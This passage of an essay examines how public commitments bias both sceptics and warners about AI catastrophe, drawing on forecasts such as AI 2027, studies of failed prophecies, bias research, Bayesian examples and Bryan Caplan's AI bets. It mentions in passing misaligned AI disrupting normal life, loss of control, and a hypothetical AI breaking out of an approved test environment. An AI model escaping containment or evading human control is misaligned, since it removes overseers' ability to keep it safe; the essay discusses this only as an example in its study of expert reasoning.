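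The evidence brought them back to the claim in their own title, so they may have accepted it too readily. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true acceleration were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. At 1.3, AI's contribution would be only about 1.2 times. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, and that OpenAI found only a small increase on a similar measure of its own progress. When an uncertain estimate contradicts a forecast this sharply, the conflict is partly a reason to doubt the estimate.

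But the authors had also accepted unwelcome evidence in 2025, and in November they discussed at length why their own model had failed. Another warner, the blogger thezvi, worries in *Quickly, There's No Time* that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the default. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher that year somewhat below 50%. He also thinks many of them should have revised their forecasts months earlier, on evidence that was already public. People desperate to see 2027 confirmed would have been unlikely to wait for METR's results.

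The revisions are good evidence that the authors can change a date in public, but they don't show how readily the authors would give up the belief that AI is dangerous. AI Futures Project said in January that its authors still expected superintelligence eventually, and perhaps soon. "Right, but at the wrong time" was another excuse on Tetlock's list, though a delay matters if it gives people longer to prepare. Kokotajlo said it had been "really nice, psychologically" to see his dates getting later, which suggests he wasn't hoping to be proved right.

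### Giving up the belief

Some people have stopped believing that AI will cause a catastrophe. A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum described believing for about a decade, after reading Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, that AI was humanity's greatest threat. The physicist David Deutsch's work on knowledge changed the writer's mind. On this view, people can invent explanations that weren't in any past data, but large language models only recombine their training data, so making them bigger would never produce a mind that could take over.

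The writer changed sides for a philosophical reason, part of which now looks weaker. AI systems are now superhuman at mathematics, as Mother Jones notes, and that is hard to reconcile with the idea that they only recombine old material. A defender of Deutsch could still reply that proving theorems is different from inventing explanations. The writer also rejected another critic's suggestion that *AI 2027* was written cynically, having once sincerely held similar views. But the post mentions no earlier public warnings and no job that depended on the danger. It therefore shows that a committed believer can change sides, but not that someone with a public reputation for warning could do so as easily.

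### *When Prophecy Fails*

Critics sometimes compare people who warn about AI to doomsday prophets, which implies that they will become more fervent if a predicted date passes without catastrophe. The usual evidence is *When Prophecy Fails*, a 1956 book by Festinger and his fellow psychologists Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter.

Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, believed that aliens had warned her in messages that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954, and that flying saucers would rescue her followers first. The psychologists and their paid observers joined the group, pretending to believe. No saucer came, and early that morning Martin announced that, according to a new message, God had called off the flood because her group had spread so much light. According to the book, followers who had avoided publicity then began telephoning newspapers and seeking converts.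 In 1957, Festinger used the case to support his theory of cognitive dissonance.

Kelly (2025), in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, used the researchers' previously sealed notes to argue that the book's central claims were false and that the group had been looking for converts all along. Martin's follower Charles Laughead wrote to editors about the prophecy in August. The book reported that apparently none of them had published his letter, but a magazine printed it in September. Three days before the flood was due, Riecken, one of the researchers, noted "a great deal of proselytizing".

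The researchers also helped to produce the behaviour they reported. Martin's followers called Riecken "Brother Henry" and thought he had spiritual importance. When the saucers failed to arrive, Riecken mocked Martin's first explanation and walked out. Laughead, who had just lost his job over the prophecy, followed him. Riecken said he was losing faith and asked for help. Laughead replied that he had given up nearly everything and added, "I can't afford to doubt." Martin wrote the message about the cancelled flood only after Riecken went back inside and declared that his doubts had gone.

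Laughead could hardly have stated his commitment more clearly, but he was encouraging a man who had pretended to need encouragement. Kelly also finds no record that Laughead promoted the prophecy in later years. The group soon broke up. Martin went on teaching for decades under another name, and 24 volumes of her teachings contain no defense of the prediction.

Kelly may go too far in saying that Martin recanted. In 1955 she told a magazine that she hadn't really expected a spaceman to pick her up physically, and Laughead suggested that perhaps their spirits had been lifted. Yet Martin had repeatedly sent her followers into the garden to meet the saucers. This sounds more like quietly rewriting the prediction than admitting an error. Kelly also accepts that members kept believing for several days, and both Martin and the Laugheads continued to believe in messages from aliens. A reader discussing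 the paper on LessWrong, in *Debunking When Prophecy Fails*, also suspected that Kelly was overselling the discrepancy, but admitted having read neither the book nor the archive.

Other studies support Kelly's account of what usually happens after a prophecy fails. Researchers who followed a Pentecostal group and a Baha'i group through failed prophecies found no surge in recruitment, and the Baha'i group lost members and enthusiasm. Some scholars of religion still hold that many groups survive such failures. Kelly replies that surviving groups are easier to find and study than those that collapsed.

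So *When Prophecy Fails* gives us no good reason to expect people who warn about AI to become more fervent if 2027 passes without disaster. Martin and the Laugheads did, however, drop a claim that events had refuted and keep the broader belief behind it. *AI 2027* could likewise drop a failed date and keep its broader warning, and whether that would be reasonable depends on how much other evidence it had for the danger.

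### Are the pressures equal?

Warners and sceptics could both be biased, but not equally. One difference is how soon events can count against their views. Suppose someone is 80% confident in the general picture behind *AI 2027*, which implies a 20% chance that AI will be able to replace human researchers by the end of 2027, while a rival picture implies a 2% chance. If AI can't do this by then, Bayes' rule lowers that confidence only to about 77%. If the picture implied a 60% chance, confidence would fall to about 62%. Moving the forecast to 2027 has therefore made the view much easier to test. But the forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down, so a slowdown would leave it untested.

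Others who warn of AI catastrophe have also made near-term forecasts. In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, Wennerberg (2026) says that the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris sees perhaps a 20% chance that misaligned AI will prevent people from living normally within a year. A year without such a disaster would be only weak evidence against him, since he thinks that outcome about 80% likely, but many people would remember only that he had predicted disaster. Sceptics have the opposite problem, because rapid progress keeps refuting their claims about what AI can't do.

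The two sides are also rewarded by different people. When Wennerberg asked at a talk by a left-wing technology critic why campaigners against data centres had so little to do with those who fear extinction, the audience laughed. Someone who stopped warning of catastrophe and became a sceptic would please an audience like that but disappoint colleagues and donors. They would also lose more by changing sides as the fear of catastrophe becomes more respectable, which is already happening. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that in November Meta's head of AI warned that people could lose control of AI, and that members of Congress called for action.

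Changing sides is probably harder for professional warners than for sceptics in the short run. A computer scientist who stops dismissing AI risk can usually keep the same job, but someone who runs a campaign to pause AI may have to resign. Warners who have said that people have a duty to act have also taken a moral position, and Kreps and colleagues found that audiences judge leaders harshly for reversing one. However, warners can respectably admit a mistake by saying that even a 10% chance of catastrophe justified precautions, while sceptics who underestimated a real danger have no comparable defence.

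Finally, experts who worry about AI catastrophe may be more likely than those who doubt it to have a public stance to defend. There seems to be no reliable count, but people often work on AI safety because they think the danger is real, and their jobs involve saying so. Many researchers who doubt the danger have never discussed it publicly. Suppose, for illustration, that there were 1,000 experts on each side, and that 800 of the worried ones had spoken out but only 100 of the others. If speaking out biased each person equally, the average bias from it would be eight times as large among the worried experts. The difference would disappear among people journalists quote by name, since all of them have taken a public stance.

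## How far should a listener discount the opinion of someone with a public stance?

Most people can't judge the technical arguments about AI risk for themselves, so they have to decide which experts to believe. Even if public stances can bias both sceptics and warners, that isn't a good reason to ignore everyone who has taken one, because a motive for holding a view doesn't make the view false. The professor who called the danger science fiction in 2016 could be right even if she is protecting her reputation.

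### Motives and arguments

People commit the genetic fallacy when they accept or reject a claim only because of where it came from. In 1941 the writer C. S. Lewis described a common version, in which someone assumes that their opponents are wrong and explains how they came to be so silly. He called it "Bulverism" after an imaginary man, Ezekiel Bulver. When Bulver was five, he heard his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother replied, "Oh you say that because you are a man," and Bulver concluded that he would never need to refute anybody.

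Lewis had followers of Freud and Marx in mind. FEE, an American free-market foundation, retells an example in which a Freudian tells people who think Elizabeth I was a great queen that they all have a mother-complex. Even if they did, she could still have been a great queen.

Lewis also imagined a man who does his accounts and concludes that he has plenty of money in the bank. If a friend suspects wishful thinking, the only way to find out is to check the sums. The man's wishes are relevant only if the sums are wrong, because they may then help to explain the mistake.

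The man's wishes would matter more if the friend couldn't see the accounts and had only his word that he could repay a loan. A habit of wishful thinking would then be a good reason to trust him less. Similarly, if the professor says only that in her expert opinion the risk is about 1%, the listener has to trust that she weighed a great deal of evidence fairly, and a bias makes that less likely. But if she argues that a particular laboratory test was badly designed, a listener who understands the test can judge the argument without considering her motives.

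Listeners often judge part of a case for themselves and take the rest on trust. Someone might follow a professor's criticism of one test without knowing that she has left out five better tests. Her motives are relevant to whether she chose her examples fairly, but not to whether the criticism is correct.

### When it is fair to call someone biased

In *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, the philosopher Ballantyne (2015) analyses "debunking", or giving less weight to what people say because one thinks they are biased. By biased, he means that they tend to judge a question unreliably, though they may still get it right. He asks what would justify a listener in thinking that someone who disagrees with them is biased.

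A listener who is sure that AI is dangerous might reason that the professor must be mistaken, and that only bias could explain her mistake, since she is intelligent and has seen the same evidence. Ballantyne rejects this reasoning, which is roughly the same as Bulver's, because it would let people dismiss anyone who disagreed with them, including those who know far more than they do.

An accusation of bias is more reasonable when the evidence allows only one sensible conclusion. Members of the Flat Earth Society have seen photographs of the Earth from space, so there is probably something wrong with how they think about its shape. But Ballantyne points out that people rarely have such decisive evidence in the disputes they care about. They don't have it for a forecast about technology that doesn't exist yet.

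He sees more promise in identifying a specific cause of bias. In an example he takes from another philosopher, David Christensen, you are at a school music contest and think Kirsten played much better than Aksel. The man next to you thinks the opposite, but you then learn he is Aksel's father. You can discount his opinion because parents tend to overrate their children, without assuming that you were right about Kirsten. But if he were also a professional contest judge, trained to avoid favouritism, you could no longer infer that he was biased just because he was Aksel's father.

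A listener could apply the same reasoning to the professor. The experiments on commitment and advocacy give some reason to believe a public stance biases people, though the case is weaker than it is for parents. The listener should then look for anything that might offset the bias, such as a history of publicly correcting her own mistakes or of making forecasts precise enough for others to score. Ballantyne doubts that people usually do this. They assume their own views are objective, so when someone disagrees, they look for what is distorting that person's judgment and not for what might improve it.

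If a blogger who has spent three years warning of extinction uses the professor's public stance to discredit her, he gives his readers the same reason to doubt him.

### Seeing bias in other people

People may also conclude that an opponent is biased because they believe they aren't biased themselves, as most people seem to. Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002), in *The Bias Blind Spot*, asked 24 Stanford students how strongly they showed eight biases, such as taking credit for success and blaming failure on circumstances. On a scale from 1 to 9, the students gave themselves an average of 5.31 and the average American 6.75. Another 30 students also rated themselves as less biased than their classmates (5.05 against 5.85), which suggests that the first group didn't just have a low opinion of the average American. Neither these students nor a later group of airport travellers claimed to procrastinate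 less than others, and procrastination is hard not to notice in oneself.

Explaining the bias to people didn't correct it. In another study by Pronin and colleagues, 79 of 91 students rated themselves as better than the average Stanford student on qualities such as dependability and selfishness. After reading that most people do this, they said how the most objective measures available would rate them. Of the 79, 63% said their ratings were accurate and 13% said they had been too modest. Since only about half of the 91 could have been better than average, at most 58% of the 79 could have been right to rate themselves that way.

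The researchers also gave 20 pairs of students a fake test of social intelligence. They told one student in each pair, chosen at random, that they had done well, and the other that they had done badly. In 15 pairs, the student with the good score thought the test was more valid than their partner did. These students then read about people's tendency to favour tests they do well on. On a seven-point scale, they thought this tendency had influenced their partner's opinion of the test (4.30) more than their own (3.57). Most of this difference came from the high scorers, who thought the low scorers were making excuses. The sample was very small, and a second question about bias found no clear difference. Still, people who feel that events in AI have proved them right may be especially quick to see bias in opponents who won't concede.

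Ballantyne compares someone who feels unbiased to a pilot flying a small plane at high altitude. Lack of oxygen can ruin her judgment while she still feels lucid, so she needs an oxygen detector and shouldn't trust her fuel calculations just because they look right. People have no equally good detector for bias. Psychologists recommend arguing against one's own first opinion, but this can leave people even more convinced of it. Ballantyne concludes that people can't dismiss as many of their opponents for bias as they would like, and so should hold their controversial beliefs with less confidence.

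*Bias Defended*, a later reply to critics, argues that an unbiased believer is generally better placed than a biased one to resist the doubts that disagreement raises. This is compatible with Ballantyne's argument, because a biased listener will feel just as entitled to the extra confidence that an unbiased listener may deserve.

Even an accurate warning about someone's motives can mislead. In *Biased Advice*, Robertson (2011) found that telling laypeople about an adviser's conflict of interest may hurt them in most cases where the advice isn't biased. Access to an unbiased adviser helped them most. A listener who learns that a professor has staked her reputation on a stance against AI risk could likewise discount her opinion too much, and would do better to also find an equally knowledgeable expert who has never taken a position.

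### What a committed sceptic's opinion is worth

To judge how far to discount a sceptic's opinion, a listener only needs to estimate how likely the sceptic would be to express it if the risk were high and how likely if it were low. The listener doesn't have to decide whether the sceptic is biased.

Suppose a listener believes AI risk is either low, or high enough to justify drastic precautions, and gives the second possibility a 10% chance. After important new evidence appears, she hears from a committed sceptic. He would have a 98% chance of continuing to dismiss the risk if it were low, and an 85% chance if it were high. These invented numbers describe someone who is very reluctant to change his mind, but slightly more likely to do so if he is wrong.

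If he dismisses the risk again, the likelihood ratio is 0.85/0.98, or about 0.87, and her estimate falls from 10% to about 9%. If he reverses, the ratio is 0.15/0.02, or 7.5, and her estimate rises to about 45%. The table compares him with an uncommitted expert, who would dismiss the risk with probability 0.8 if it were low and 0.2 if it were high, and with someone who would dismiss it whether it were low or high.

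| Speaker | Listener's estimate after a dismissal | Listener's estimate after a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Uncommitted expert | 2.7% | 31% |
| Committed sceptic | 8.8% | 45% |
| Someone who always dismisses the risk | 10% | (never happens) |

The more committed a speaker is to his public stance, the less his dismissal of AI risk should reassure a listener. But even a dismissal that is worthless as evidence should leave her at 10%, where she started. If she becomes more worried about AI because she hears a sceptic protecting his reputation, she is committing Lewis's fallacy by treating his motive as evidence that he is wrong.

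If a sceptic's reversal would raise the listener's estimate, a dismissal must lower it, though by much less. Before the sceptic speaks, she should expect a 96.7% chance that her estimate will fall by about 1.2 percentage points and a 3.3% chance that it will rise by about 35 points. Weighted by their probabilities, these changes cancel out, as they must if her estimates are consistent.

If the professor gives a probability, the listener could try to correct it for bias. Being assigned a side had about the same effect on the debaters' factual beliefs as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.15. If the professor's public stance has biased her by the same amount, correcting for it would raise her estimate of the risk from 1% to only about 1.15%. Applying the same correction ten times would raise it to about 4%. Nobody has measured how ten years of defending a position affects an expert's judgment,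 so the right correction could be larger, but the listener would need a reason to think so other than disliking the professor's answer.

### One convert among fifty

A listener should be moved much more when a sceptic she picked in advance changes his mind than when she reads about a convert in the news. Suppose there are 50 committed sceptics like the one above. If the risk is low, we should expect one of them to change his mind anyway (50 × 0.02). If it is high, we should expect seven or eight to do so (50 × 0.15). A single convert, even a famous one, is therefore about what we would expect if the risk were low.

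The next table shows what the listener should believe if she starts at 10% and learns how all 50 responded.

| Reversals among 50 sceptics | Listener's estimate that the risk is high |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% |
| 1 | 0.08% |
| 2 | 0.7% |
| 3 | 5.5% |
| 4 | 34% |
| 5 | 81% |

If she hears only about the one convert and treats him as a sceptic she had chosen beforehand, she will end up 45% confident. If she learns that the other 49 haven't changed their minds, her confidence should be below 0.1%. The convert's reasons are no worse in the second case, but 49 other people presumably considered similar reasons and weren't persuaded.

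She often won't know what the others think. Suppose journalists always find and report a convert if there is one. The chance of at least one convert among the 50 is about 64% if the risk is low and nearly 100% if it is high. The likelihood ratio of such a story is then only about 1.6, which should raise her probability that the risk is high from 10% to 15%. Ballantyne mentions a similar problem in court, where a sensible juror may discount even an unbiased expert because lawyers look for experts who support their side. A campaign group also selects for agreement when it puts a former sceptic on stage.

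#### What the calculation assumes

In the table, 50 opinions take a listener from 10% to 0.01%. Few people would move that far, and they would be right not to, because the calculation assumes that, given the true level of risk, each sceptic decides independently. Real experts read the same papers and listen to one another. Suppose the 50 sceptics instead formed five groups of ten, and everyone in a group always moved together. If one group reversed, the listener would see ten converts, but she should count them as one reversal and the other four groups as four dismissals. That would put her probability of high risk at 32%, whereas ten independent reversals would have made her almost certain that the risk was high.

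A listener can therefore be better off accepting some bias to get independent information. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Park and Squintani, 2024) models a leader choosing between two advisers. One shares most of the leader's views, but his information is imprecise or overlaps with what the leader already knows. The other is more biased but has independent or more precise information. Someone who worries about AI may likewise learn more from a stubborn robotics engineer than from a friend who has read the same blog posts.

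A sceptic's evidence may also overlap with the listener's own. If he reversed because of a report that she had already read and taken into account, she learns from his reversal only that the report impressed him too. She would count the report twice if she applied the full ratio of 7.5.

The calculation also assumes that sceptics reverse more often when the risk is high. If they reversed only because alarm had become fashionable, they would do so equally often whether the risk was high or low, and their reversals would not be evidence either way. It also assumes that all 50 are equally committed and that anyone who changes his mind says so, though some would probably keep quiet. The listener should also count warners who have become less worried, because they are evidence in the other direction and leaving them out would distort her picture.

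### Why a biased adviser can be useful

The committed sceptic's reversal told the listener more than the uncommitted expert's warning because the sceptic was so unlikely to reverse. In *The value of biased information*, Calvert (1985) modelled mathematically how a rational decision maker uses imperfect political advice. Myers (1998) applies this model to foreign policy in *When biased advice is a good thing*, and argues that a biased adviser who makes an unexpected recommendation warns a leader about the harm a proposal could do in a way that a neutral adviser can't. For example, a president should take particular notice if a general who nearly always favours military action advises against it.

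This makes the biased adviser more useful for some decisions but not for others. Suppose a legislator would vote for expensive restrictions on AI only if she thought there was at least a 40% chance that the risk was high. The uncommitted expert can't change her vote, because even his warning would raise her estimate only from 10% to 31%. A warning from the committed sceptic could change it, but there is only about a 3% chance that he will give one. If she were instead willing to drop a cheap precaution once her estimate fell below 5%, she should ask the uncommitted expert, because his dismissal would lower it to 2.7%, while the sceptic's would leave it near 9%.

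Calvert also showed that in certain reasonable circumstances, a rational decision maker should practise selective exposure, which usually means preferring sources that support what one already thinks. So the preference for supportive reading that Jonas and colleagues found in their experiments needn't always be a mistake. A different model, in *Optimal Decisions of a Rational Agent in the Presence of Biased Information* (2020), leads to the opposite advice. In that model, a listener trying to work out which of two events happened makes the fewest errors, on average, by choosing sources fully biased against the event she thought more likely. On that model, someone who thinks AI risk is probably low should consult people who are committed to warning about it.

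To use biased advice in this way, a listener has to know which way the adviser leans, and a public stance helps with this. Everyone knows what to expect from the professor, so they will notice if she says something else. An expert with the same bias who has never spoken publicly could mislead them more easily.

### What makes a convert persuasive

Ordinary listeners may not reason like the legislator. *Conversion Messages and Attitude Change* (Lyons, Hasell and colleagues, 2019) studied how people respond to a real convert, the environmental writer Mark Lynas. He had helped lead the movement against genetically modified (GM) crops before deciding he was wrong and publicly supporting them.

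In 2017 the researchers showed 727 American adults one of three videos made from a talk by Lynas. In the first, he gave four arguments for GM crops, including that they need less insecticide and benefit farmers in developing countries. In the second, which was about as long, he also described his old beliefs and called them myths. The third was longer and added his explanation of how he had changed his mind. He had realised he was defending the science of climate change while ignoring the science of GM crops.

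Lyons and colleagues expected that viewers might trust Lynas more for admitting a mistake when it was against his interests to do so, but found no clear sign of it. On a seven-point scale, the two conversion videos raised his credibility by only 0.02 and 0.13 points compared with the plain one, differences that could easily be chance. Viewers did rate his arguments about 0.28 points stronger in each conversion video, and people who found the arguments stronger had more favourable attitudes to GM crops. The researchers estimate that, by making his arguments seem stronger, the conversion videos improved attitudes by about a fifth of a standard deviation, but his longer explanation made no detectable difference.

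The conversion may still have mattered. All three videos contained the same four arguments, so something else must have made them seem stronger in the conversion videos. Viewers might have reasoned, much as the legislator would, that arguments that persuaded a former opponent must be good. They could draw that conclusion without believing Lynas was unusually honest. Or the rebuttals could have made the arguments seem stronger, since only the conversion videos stated the objections to GM crops and answered them. To separate these explanations, the researchers would have needed another video in which someone who had always supported GM crops answered the same objections.

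The study also only partly hid the conversion from the comparison group. Of the people who saw the plain video, 54% said Lynas had changed his mind, compared with just over 90% of those who saw the other videos. Some may have guessed because the title page said he had written books on climate change. If a conversion makes a speaker more credible, this would have made the effect harder to detect. Viewers also gave their opinions of GM crops before rating the arguments, so some may have rated the arguments highly because they already agreed with them.

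Lyons and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which converts gained credibility. In a 1973 study, people put more trust in speakers who had abandoned a comfortable position. In a 1975 study, a reformed alcoholic arguing against drink made a better impression than a lifelong teetotaller. The results may depend on the subject. Only 8% of the people who watched Lynas said they knew a lot about GM crops, and fewer than a fifth thought the issue very important. An audience that had argued about AI for years might care more about whether a speaker had changed sides.

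*Re-Routing Persuasion*, by Conlin, Kumble and colleagues, tested conversion messages on a more resistant audience, American adults who hadn't been vaccinated against COVID-19. Compared with one-sided messages, conversion messages improved their attitudes to vaccination but didn't directly reduce their resistance to getting vaccinated. According to the University of Kansas' *Study shows narrative conversion messages boost attitudes about COVID vaccinations*, the researchers think readers first recognised their own doubts in the convert and then examined the arguments more carefully. A former sceptic of AI risk might get a similar hearing from people who still share the old doubts. Those listeners could check their reaction by asking whether the arguments would have seemed as good from someone who had always been worried.

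## What makes it easier to revise a public stance?

Scientists seem to overestimate how much an error will damage their reputations, so telling them this might help some of them admit one. For people whose fears are realistic, something else would have to change, such as when they state their views or what they have to admit. Any good method should help public sceptics accept alarming evidence and public warners accept reassuring evidence.

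### Having to explain oneself

*Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) tested whether people think better when they expect to justify their opinions. The 325 participants gave their views on four political issues, including capital punishment and a freeze on nuclear weapons. Some wrote down their private thoughts about each issue before stating a view, and others did so afterwards. Some participants knew their answers were anonymous. The rest expected to defend their views to another participant, who was a liberal, a conservative or someone whose politics they didn't know.

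Two coders scored the complexity of the written thoughts from 1 to 7. Someone who called capital punishment barbaric and couldn't understand why anyone disagreed would score 1. Someone who thought a few crimes deserved death but worried about executing innocent people would score 3.

| Whom participants expected to answer to | Complexity if they wrote before stating a view | Complexity if they wrote after stating a view |
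|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Someone with unknown politics | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

Expecting to talk to a stranger made people's thinking more complex if they hadn't yet taken a position, and simpler if they had. Both groups knew about the conversation from the start, so advance warning wasn't enough unless people also did their thinking before they committed themselves.

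Stating a view first didn't make people's thinking simpler when nobody was going to question them, which suggests that an audience causes some of the harm. But a private commitment may still have made their thinking more one-sided. Most participants leaned liberal, and those with no audience listed 2.26 liberal thoughts per issue if they had already stated a view, compared with 1.75 if they hadn't.

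The differences in complexity are at most about three-quarters of a point on a seven-point scale, and a complex opinion isn't necessarily correct. Someone who says without qualification that the Earth is round would score 1. The participants also received no new evidence, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have responded to it.

People can revise a public stance more easily when they don't know what their audience wants to hear. Participants who thought first and then expected to meet a liberal gave more liberal opinions than those with no audience (5.49 against 4.80 on a seven-point scale), and those expecting a conservative gave more conservative ones (4.37). In an interview with Beck (2017), Tetlock described "elastic-band shifts", in which people move towards their audience's view and return to their earlier view once the audience has gone. An AI researcher who sounds more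 worried at a safety conference, or less worried at a meeting of investors, may not have changed her mind.

Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the research and concluded that only some kinds of accountability improve thinking. One condition that helps is an audience that cares more about how people reached a judgment than about which judgment they reached. An expert can then abandon a conclusion without being judged worse for it. The drawback is that an audience that looks only at the reasoning may never notice when careful reasoning has led to a wrong conclusion. It makes sense to judge results too when events will soon settle a question, but when a catastrophe may be decades away, people mostly have only the reasoning to judge.

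The professor interviewed in 2016 can still apply this to her next interview. If a journalist asks her about a new incident, she could spend a day writing down the considerations on both sides before giving him a quote.

### Saying in advance what would change one's mind

She could also commit in advance to how she will interpret new evidence. This commitment doesn't tie her to a conclusion, so it needn't make her more stubborn.

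Ebersole (2019), in *Pre-commitment and Updating Beliefs*, had participants predict how well they would do at a difficult anagram task. Some reported their predictions before the task and others only afterwards. Those who reported beforehand made predictions that were further from their results, and they changed their beliefs about their verbal ability more. Hindsight probably explains the difference. Someone who vaguely expected to solve 12 anagrams and solves 5 can tell herself afterwards that she expected about 7, which gives her little reason to reconsider. If she wrote down 12 beforehand, the miss is hard to ignore.

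Ebersole also checked whether people had misremembered their first ratings of their verbal ability, and this didn't seem to explain the result. The effect was strongest among people who tested their own predictions directly. How much people changed their beliefs was also related to how valid they thought the task was, so anyone who does badly can hold on to their belief by deciding that anagrams measure nothing important.

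In Ebersole's last experiment, people evaluated new scientific studies before they knew the results. Their initial beliefs then no longer predicted their evaluations, and they changed their beliefs more. People who are sceptical of AI risk or warn about it could likewise judge the methods of AI safety tests before seeing the results. However, people can change their minds as much as they promised to and still change them too little. The psychologists in McDiarmid's study changed their beliefs about as much as they had predicted, but generally less than Bayes' rule required.

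Suppose the professor puts the risk of catastrophe at 1%. She thinks there is a 10% chance that within a year an AI system will break out of a test environment that independent security experts had approved. She announces that if this happens, she will raise her estimate to 4%. To be consistent, she must also lower it to about 0.67% if it doesn't happen, because the two possible estimates have to average out at today's 1%:

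0.1 × 4% + 0.9 × 0.67% ≈ 1%

Because she requires the experts' approval in advance, she can't credibly blame a badly designed environment afterwards. If the breakout happens, she can raise her estimate by following her own published rule, which is less embarrassing than giving in to critics. But she could still have chosen an event so unlikely that she would never have to change her mind, and readers should check for that.

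### Bryan Caplan's exams

A bet is a more formal version of such an announcement. The economist Bryan Caplan, of George Mason University, is known for betting against dramatic predictions. After ChatGPT got a D on one of his midterm exams, Caplan wrote in *AI Bet!* that enthusiasm for AI looked to him like "mass hysteria". In January 2023 he bet $500 against Matthew Barnett, a researcher at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI. Barnett would win if, by 30 January 2029, an AI system got an A on at least five of Caplan's six most recent midterms. Caplan would mark the exams, but Barnett could appeal to another economist.

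The evidence came quickly. About three months after the first attempt, GPT-4 scored 73 out of 100 on the same exam, an A. Caplan had relied on the observation that at least 95% of new technologies disappoint, and in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A* he wrote, "Base rates have clearly failed me." He wondered whether GPT-4 had seen his answers online, so he tried an exam for a new course. GPT-4 got the highest score in the class, and Caplan called it "the real deal" in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*.

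Caplan had a reputation to protect. In The Guardian's *This economist won every bet he made on the future* (2023), he said he had won all 23 of his bets decided by then, but would probably lose this one and had rethought his view. The bet seems to have made it easier for him to revise his view, because he had already said what would count as success and had marked the exams himself.

Caplan changed his mind but didn't concede the bet. The rules didn't require him to, because GPT-4 had earned only one of the five A's needed. He still saw a 10–15% chance of winning by luck, and noted that inflation was reducing the value of what he might have to pay. In *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, Barnett graded the exam himself, also gave it an A, and agreed that he wasn't yet sure current AI could win.

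Caplan's reversal also didn't extend to AI risk. In the same interview he called it a "bizarre" argument that an AI system able to improve itself would quickly become all-powerful and destroy humanity. The two positions are consistent, because an AI system can pass an economics exam without being dangerous. But a sceptic who wants to test her view of AI risk has to choose a test whose outcome would change how dangerous she thinks AI is.

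Barnett himself lost an earlier bet. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, he and Tamay Besiroglu offered to bet against people who thought AI might reach extremely dangerous levels within three to seven years. In November 2022 Barnett announced that he would probably lose, and published an explanation of how his views had changed. About two months later he made the bet with Caplan, this time on the side of rapid progress. He conceded the earlier bet in March 2023, and Besiroglu conceded that December.

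#### Who decides, and who gloats

People who want to win a bet may misread the result. Scott Alexander bet that AI would soon be able to draw at least three of five complicated scenes correctly. Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* recounts that he declared victory after three months, but his opponent's evaluators accepted only one picture, partly because a llama had no clear bell on its tail and a basketball was more orange than red. An independent judge is useful for this reason, particularly when the question is less concrete than what a picture shows.

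Bets can also make being wrong more humiliating. After losing a bet to Caplan about unemployment, the economist Tyler Cowen complained that bets focus too much on the competitors. Caplan (2016) replied that pundits refuse to define victory in advance, and some of his readers soon began arguing about whether he had gloated. Cowen and Caplan could both be right, because a clear definition of victory makes an error harder to deny, but naming a winner gives the loser another reason to want to deny it.

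### Why extinction is hard to bet on

Someone who bets that humanity will die out can't collect the winnings, so Caplan (2017) describes a bet in which he paid the pessimist, Yudkowsky, first. Caplan gave him $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hadn't ended the world by 1 January 2030. Caplan observed that he was mainly betting on interest rates, because $100 invested at 5.5% above inflation would double by then.

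The arrangement is therefore hard to distinguish from a loan. Let *p* be the chance that AI ends the world by 2030 and *r* the yearly interest rate, above inflation, at which Yudkowsky could borrow elsewhere. If money were his only concern, he would benefit on average when

2 × (1 − *p*) < (1 + *r*)¹³

If Yudkowsky could borrow at 2%, he should accept the bet only if he thought the chance of doom was above about 35%. At 4%, the threshold would be about 17%, and at just over 5.5% he should accept even if he thought there was no chance of doom. An outsider who doesn't know his interest rate can't infer his beliefs from the bet. Yudkowsky said the bet didn't necessarily represent a strong opinion. He had lost two large bets in 2016 and was half-jokingly trying to use Caplan's winning record to save the world.

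A bet on a smaller disaster avoids some of these problems. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan describes a bet with Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity recommender GiveWell and the charity funder Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if, in any year up to the end of 2044, the world's economic output is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. Karnofsky would expect to profit if he thought the chance of either outcome happening was above one in six. The loser must also concede publicly within three months.

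But Karnofsky would win the same amount whether AI made everyone rich or ruined the economy, so a loss for Caplan wouldn't necessarily show that he had underestimated the danger. Caplan also judges the outcome of the bet himself. And the bet may not be settled for many years, so it's of little use to anyone who has to decide soon whether to take precautions.

### Making a concession cheaper

Karnofsky had publicly changed his mind about AI risk long before this bet. In 2012 he published a detailed criticism of the Singularity Institute, later renamed MIRI. One of his objections was that its arguments neglected the possibility of building AI as a tool that gives people information and doesn't act on its own. In 2016 he published an account of how he had changed his mind on three issues, including the danger of advanced AI. He had assumed that AI experts had good reasons for being unconcerned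 and just hadn't bothered to explain them, but he came to doubt this as he got to know the field.

Karnofsky had criticised particular arguments and a particular organisation, and hadn't ridiculed the idea that AI could be dangerous. He could therefore explain which of his assumptions had failed and keep the rest. His account gives other people an example to follow, but a single case can't show whether such examples make reversals more common. He also worked among people who admire open changes of mind, an advantage many public sceptics lack.

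People can also save face by attributing their change of mind to new evidence. Caplan gave his post about GPT-4 the subtitle "When the answers change, I change my mind", which makes revising an opinion sound sensible. This explanation is often accurate, because a reasonable forecast can turn out wrong. But the person may keep the way of thinking that produced the error. Caplan admitted that base rates had failed him, yet in the bet with Karnofsky he again expected AI to follow the pattern of earlier technologies, such as electricity and the internet. He may be right this time, since quadrupling the world economy is much harder than passing exams.

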